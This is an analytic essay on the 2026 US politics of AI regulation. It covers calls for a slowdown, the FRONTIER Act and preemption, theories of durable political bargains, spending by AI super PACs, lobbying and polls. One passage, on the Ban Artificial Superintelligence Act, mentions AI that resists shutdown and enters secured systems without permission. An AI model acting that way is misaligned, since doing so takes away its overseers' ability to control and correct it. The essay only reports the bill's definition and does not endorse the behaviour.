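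Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His position is easier for innovation-first supporters to accept because each company would decide for itself when to wait. It does not help in the example of the two companies that would both like to wait but don't dare to.

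Trump rejected the idea more bluntly. Axios reported in September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His approach would leave decisions about dangerous models to one person's judgment, which Ball and Carson had both objected to in June.

Critics can fairly ask whether the leading companies would benefit from a slowdown. If a leader scores 100 on some measure of ability and improves by 10 points a year, a challenger that scores 60 and improves by 20 catches up in four years. If both halve their pace, it takes eight. Some people distrusted Amodei's motives even before his September essay. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* called the June controls inexplicable but accused him of wanting rules for everyone except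 himself. That charge is hard to reconcile with his support for a power that could block Anthropic's own models. Incumbency also doesn't fully explain who supports the slowdown, since Zuckerberg runs one of the largest companies in the industry and did not want it.

Someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years could object from the other direction that the letter calls for tools that governments should already be using. Building a system to verify a slowdown might take years, and companies would keep improving their models in the meantime. The signatories could answer that a slowdown nobody can verify would soon collapse. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest starting work on verification early, whether or not one favors using it. An accelerationist may still object to building a verification system, because a government able to slow AI down may be more tempted to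 do so.

Neither the letter nor the essay had produced a binding agreement on pace by early December. The White House Accord concerned oversight inside companies rather than pace. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though his colleagues had just elected him chair of the House Democratic caucus. He wanted Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrived in January.

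### A halt

William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who won a House seat in November after campaigning against local data centers, has called for a pause in AI development. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support emerging for kill switches and for bans on superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. These measures could slow AI by limiting where companies can run it, though many voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

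An accelerationist has almost nothing to gain from a general pause, which would delay harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones. A pause that lasts until people can control AI systems would also be hard to end, because researchers have no agreed test for control. Supporters might accept an expiry date to win votes, but development could then resume before anyone knew how to control the systems.

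A ban on superintelligence could appeal even to people who think such a system is decades away, because they would lose little by forbidding it now and companies could keep selling today's models. But an enforceable ban has to stop developers before they succeed, so legislators would need to forbid something measurable, such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing. A high limit might fail to prevent superintelligence if developers found more efficient methods, and a low one would stop ordinary products too, giving people who had expected to lose little a reason to oppose the ban.

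## What makes agreements hold or fail

In June 2026 OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, named California's SB 53 as a foundation for a national law. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan agreed on a preemption clause the following month, but by November Trahan was rewriting it. Political scientists, legal scholars and participants in the AI debate offer five explanations for why some agreements last longer than others.

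### Core beliefs and details

The political scientist Paul Sabatier studied policy disputes that ran for a decade or more, many of them about the environment. In his advocacy coalition framework, published in 1988, people who share beliefs about a policy form loose coalitions that work together for years. Their deepest beliefs are about basic values. Next are "policy core" beliefs about one field, such as how serious a problem is and whether government or the market should handle it. "Secondary" beliefs are about details such as budgets and deadlines. Sabatier predicted that coalitions would give up secondary beliefs long before any core belief.

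In AI policy, whether a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it is a core question. The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 fits the prediction. Once legislators dropped the ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk", the two sides could settle the size of fines and the deadline for reporting incidents. New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way.

Obernolte's record is a harder test. He supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then accepted a three-year freeze, then a clause covering only three subjects, but he has not endorsed Trahan's floor. If his core belief is that developers should face one national rule, he has conceded only details, which fits the framework. But almost any outcome would fit if people decided afterwards which beliefs were core. It would be fairer to name the core belief now. The prediction would then fail if Obernolte accepted a floor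 in 2027 and got little in return.

Sabatier and his colleague Hank Jenkins-Smith also expected groups with a material interest to change their positions more easily than groups that exist to promote a cause. OpenAI fit this well in 2026, when it backed a liability shield in Illinois in the spring and accepted compulsory outside assessments in September. The company moved towards the safety-first side within months, and it can also move back.

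Later work on the framework suggests that opponents negotiate seriously when a stalemate hurts both of them. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht describes the domestic fight over AI as a stalemate, with neither a moratorium on state laws nor substantive regulation. He thinks this hurts accelerationists more than they realize. While they argue that no law is necessary, other people are writing the laws that Congress will eventually pass. Careless companies cause harms that turn the public against the technology, and moderate politicians have no record on AI risk to defend in the 2028 primaries. Few accelerationists seem to have noticed the damage to their position when he wrote, which may explain why they were in no hurry to negotiate.

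### Fear of the next step

Passing one law can make another more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes several ways this can happen. The first law may make the second cheaper to carry out, as a register of gun owners would for gun confiscation. It may also change what voters consider reasonable, or give more power to people who want to go further.

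In the earlier invented example, a licensing system cost $20 billion. Suppose $3 billion of that would pay for collecting information about developers, and that money has already been spent under a disclosure law. Licensing would now cost another $17 billion, so a legislator who values it at $18 billion would vote for it, despite being no more worried about AI than before. A skeptic who foresaw this would have a good reason to fight the disclosure law.

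If this explanation is right, people will resist a mild measure most when it makes a strict one easier. The White House's rejection of Utah's HB 286 is consistent with that, though the administration may have objected to any state law. Support for CAISI is evidence against this explanation. A capable testing agency would make licensing much easier to run, yet Dean Ball and other innovation-first supporters want one, and Ball thinks it makes licensing less likely. People evidently weigh the risk that a mild measure will lead to a strict one against the benefits of the mild measure.

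Skeptics can point to bills that followed SB 53. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it would pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Today's models arguably meet the first two criteria, so the bill's scope could depend heavily on how courts read the third.

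SB 53 probably did not lead to this bill. California has not yet published its first summary of incident reports, so the law has given Congress little new information. The attack on Hugging Face in July is a more likely cause. SB 53 may still have made AI regulation seem more normal, but that is difficult to measure.

Safety-first advocates have a similar fear about preemption. Once Congress has displaced state rules on three subjects, it can add a fourth with one more sentence in a later bill. Each side might therefore accept the other's first step if it could be sure that no more would follow.

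### Promises that a later Congress can break

Nobody can guarantee that a legislative deal will last, because each Congress can repeal what an earlier one passed and a president can enforce a law weakly. In *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (1988), Barry Weingast and William Marshall explain why this makes trading votes risky. If legislators who want a dam trade votes with legislators who want a regulatory program, the dam's supporters can vote against the program once the dam is built. A trade is safer when both sides receive their benefits at the same time and would lose them together.

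The July version of the FRONTIER Act fails that test, because states would lose their powers at once while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Suppose safety-first advocates value the federal duties at 10 if officials enforce them and at 0 if they don't, and value the state rules they would give up at 7. They should accept only if they think the chance of enforcement is above 70 percent. If they put it at 50 percent, because the administration prefers voluntary standards, the duties are worth 5 to them, so they should refuse.

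Elections can also undo a bargain before it becomes law. Trahan announced her proposed federal floor 16 days after the Democrats won both houses, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may advance the bill without Obernolte. Ted Lieu has also moved toward a floor. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. By November 2026 he was rejecting any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling and was writing one that set a floor.

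Trahan may have changed the clause because she found her critics convincing, and nothing had obliged her to keep the July text. But Obernolte now has a reason to ask how long any new agreement would last. The two sides also seldom want a deal at the same time before an election, because the side that expects to gain seats wants to wait and the other wants to hurry. Leicht wanted a deal before the midterms partly because even a sympathetic Democratic majority could not pass a partisan bill through the Senate.

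Legislators can make promises more believable. They can give the duties and the preemption clause the same start and end dates. They can add an inseverability clause, which would cancel the preemption if a court struck down the duties. They can also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules in case a president is reluctant to.

The Senate's 60-vote requirement also offers some protection, because it would make a federal AI law hard to repeal. A spokesman for the innovation-first campaign group Leading the Future cited the same requirement as a warning to supporters of regulation, NDTV Profit reports. Neglect is a larger danger than repeal. CAISI still exists, but with a small budget and no permanent director it can do much less than its supporters intended.

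### The price of talking to opponents

An advocacy group needs allies, who may object if it negotiates with the other side. Leicht recommended private talks partly for this reason, since safety groups would suffer for having negotiated even if the talks failed. He also thought the other side would see a public offer as a sign of desperation.

In his account, political money could make it even riskier to associate with safety advocates. A campaign group with $100 million could call congressional offices, read out a list of safety organizations, and say it hoped the office was not talking to them. Groups working on jobs or child safety might then stop inviting safety advocates to their meetings to avoid attracting the same opponents.

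If safety groups reject deals because those deals would hurt their allies, they should support one that spares those allies even if it does no more for frontier safety. Something close to this happened in 2026. The July bill lacked the June draft's whistleblower protections and funding for CAISI, so in some ways it did less for frontier safety, but its narrower preemption clause still won over safety and consumer groups. The evidence is ambiguous, because researchers such as Charlie Bullock had disliked the June draft's broad clause for their own reasons.

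Even safety advocates who welcomed the bill were wary of preemption. Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the bill in August as proof that Congress could debate serious measures. But in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) also called preemption a losing issue with voters and warned that it could derail measures with broader support. His position lets a group favor federal rules without telling its allies in the states that it would trade away their laws.

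Innovation-first donors have faced opposition from their own allies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give as much again, but NDTV Profit reports that he backed out of the second gift after strong objections from OpenAI employees. In that case, the opposition arose from fighting safety advocates rather than talking to them. A company that needs to keep its researchers may therefore find compromise easier than a long campaign.

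### When more people join the argument

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight in which the crowd decides who wins. The losing side tries to draw in more of the crowd, but it can't control what the newcomers want. Similarly, Leicht predicted that growing attention to jobs and child safety would reduce the influence of both AI camps.

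The people who joined the debate in 2026 were mostly angry about data centers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents an August survey of 1,000 American adults in which 65 percent opposed building data centers in their communities, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. When the researchers asked people why they were opposed, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, the answer closest to the concerns behind SB 53.

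Opposition to data centers may be about more than noise and water, however. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the economy, including inequality and the power of technology billionaires. A frontier safety law would do little about any of these, so if they are why voters are angry, voters could be just as angry after Congress passes the FRONTIER Act.

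The new Congress's agenda reflects the wider range of concerns. Crowell & Moring list data centers, workers' welfare and civil rights alongside frontier safety. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs that data centers cause. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties but had not reached a vote. A bill about electricity costs is easier to explain to voters, which supports Leicht's prediction.

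Attention has helped frontier safety in another way, because a legislator who feels pressure to do something about AI may vote for whichever serious bill is ready. So the newcomers make a narrow deal between the two original sides less important, but they may give Congress a reason to pass one.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

An agreement can last because some of its supporters profit from it, which should worry people. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in a 1983 article about laws that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, the illegal sellers, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and both groups wanted to keep it.

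In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually win. Economists call this "capture", meaning that a rule or an agency comes to serve the companies it was supposed to control.

A sensible rule could please both companies and safety advocates, so their agreement doesn't prove regulatory capture. The details of the rule are better evidence. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, gives an example from American pollution law. The government could have limited how much sulfur a new power plant released and let its owner decide how to comply. Instead, the rules pushed plants to install expensive scrubbers, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. The requirement did little extra for clean air, but it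 helped producers of high-sulfur coal, because their customers had less reason to switch.

In AI policy, a similar detail would be a duty that costs small rivals a lot without making a catastrophe less likely, such as a license for models far below the frontier. The main American bills don't seem to impose such a duty, because their thresholds exempt most small companies. Stronger evidence could come after a law takes effect. If many companies kept their revenue just under $500 million, or sold themselves to larger companies shortly before reaching that threshold, the law would probably be discouraging competition.

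Large companies can also benefit from a rule that is too weak, as they might have from the Illinois liability shield. Researchers could look for this kind of capture by comparing what companies did before and after a law. If a company's legal risk fell while its safety spending and test results stayed the same, safety advocates would have made a concession and got nothing in return.

### Money in the 2026 elections

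Companies and donors also show what they want through their political spending. In 2026, two networks of super PACs fought over AI. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit with donor details from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

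| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rule that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei; Anthropic, through an associated nonprofit |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on the Bores race | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
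| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

A tracker that Stan cites counts $79 million in AI super PAC spending, well below the networks' combined totals, but it covers only House and Senate races. Leading the Future also spent on state candidates, including more than $2 million on Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember and co-author of the RAISE Act, lost even though more AI money was spent for him than against him. Sledge calculates from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, slightly less than the table's figures indicate. That was 42 percent of their spending on primaries.

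Leading the Future could claim that it had shown legislators the political risk of regulating AI. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's next member of Congress will probably hold similar views. Before the vote, Leicht argued that a campaign meant to frighten legislators needs an indisputable result, and he correctly predicted that this one would be disputed whoever won. One race with several candidates can't show whether $8 million of attacks had more effect than $15 million of support.

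The networks' win rates in November are even weaker evidence of their influence. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85 percent of their congressional races and those backed by Public First won 59 percent, but Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. A week before the election, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

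The money also did not reliably buy agreement. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Since the group says it wants a national rule, McAdams might support the kind of bargain Obernolte and Trahan tried to write. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat the group also backed, put more emphasis on innovation and competitiveness.

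Some donors have had doubts about this spending. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor that the super PAC Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again. But UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the super PAC plans to spend in the 2028 campaign. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, says it will oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. In 2026 it spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates, including a sitting Democratic congressman from California, and both lost. A legislator who compromises may therefore attract attacks from either side.

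### What companies say and what they lobby for

Voters can look up who paid for an advertisement, but lobbying is harder to follow. Companies must disclose on federal forms how much they spent and which bills their lobbyists discussed, but not whether they wanted a bill to pass. A company could therefore praise regulation in public and spend millions of dollars on lobbying without leaving an official record of which side it was on.

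Leaked or released documents sometimes show what companies ask for in private. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. At about the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for global regulation of AI. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can want regulation and dislike a particular draft. But OpenAI had objected to treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, a rule that would have put its own products under some of the strictest requirements.

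Leicht noticed a similar gap in 2026, when OpenAI had published a plan for preparing society for rapid AI progress while accelerationist campaigners were still trying to defeat mild state bills. He thought the plan might be a "fig leaf" to satisfy worried employees and legislators. OpenAI's later support for outside audits makes that less likely, because the company named specific bills that could bind it. OpenAI and its president, Brockman, are also separate donors, so his gifts to Leading the Future don't prove what OpenAI's lobbyists said.

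Anthropic's spending matches its stated position more closely, since it asks for stricter rules and funds people who want them. Sledge notes that the company barred Public First's associated nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donation on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for research can spend more of its other money on campaigns. The match between Anthropic's position and its spending doesn't settle Andreessen's charge, since a bootlegger would support the law in public and in private. A better test would be whether Anthropic kept supporting a rule that clearly cost it more than it cost its rivals.

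### What the public and the experts want

Surveys can show whether an agreement among politicians has support outside Washington. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked the same questions of the public and of experts who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked people how they would trade safety rules against speed. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

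| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Is the greater worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 US-based AI experts | The same question | Not far enough 56%, too far 28% |
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%, speed first 9% |
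| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Should society give AI safety research more priority? | More 70% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same researchers | What pace of AI progress would make you most optimistic? | Slower 35%, current 27%, faster 38% |

The researchers' answers resemble the wider pattern in AI policy. Most wanted more safety research, but they split almost evenly on whether AI should advance faster or slower. The experts in Pew's survey were far more optimistic about AI than the public, but nearly the same share of each group worried about weak regulation. These surveys all came before the attack on Hugging Face, so concern may be higher now.

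Measured support for AI rules depends heavily on wording. In Gallup's survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 80 percent of the same respondents chose rules when the question mentioned slower development. Support might fall further if a question specified how much slower development would be, or mentioned China, because about eight in ten respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The question about slower development also combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about the security of their personal data.

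Polls on SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 differed much more. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, described a bill that required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had been careless. About six in ten Californian voters supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, mentioned a new state agency, companies leaving the state and heavy fines for small startups in its question. Fewer than three in ten supported the bill when it was described this way. The Chamber's description was misleading about startups, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The institute's description left out the costs, so neither poll shows what voters would think after hearing a fair argument from both sides.

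The 2026 exit polls have a different weakness. In NBC's poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But the question covered only data centers and AI, and people tend to call a subject important when asked about it directly. Asked separately to choose the country's most important problem from six options, none of them AI, 39 percent of voters chose the economy and 33 percent the state of democracy, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also describes data centers as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

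Politicians can safely conclude from these surveys that voters would not punish them for supporting AI safety rules. But none of the surveys asked voters to choose between a federal floor and full preemption. Negotiators therefore have considerable freedom on the questions that divide them most, but they can't rely on public opinion to settle those questions.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

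On November 19, the day Trahan published her outline, House members announced a new AI caucus. Its leaders are Don Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). That is a small share of the party's House members, but they joined while the White House was still resisting AI regulation.

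The caucus says it will look for "targeted" measures that reduce AI's dangers without holding back innovation. Members can join without endorsing audits, preemption or a kill switch, so joining commits them to little and shows only modest agreement. A caucus can't send a bill to the House floor, and it must register again in each new Congress under House rules. A select committee on AI could have more authority, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own power. The number of Republican members who cosponsor a bill with binding duties will be a better measure of the caucus's influence than its total membership.

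The caucus's most useful work may come after the next serious incident. Its members plan to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to work out what went wrong and advise Congress. People who disagree about regulation could then at least start from the same facts, which they often lacked after the Hugging Face attack. But a caucus has no power to demand documents, so it would rely on the company involved to provide them.
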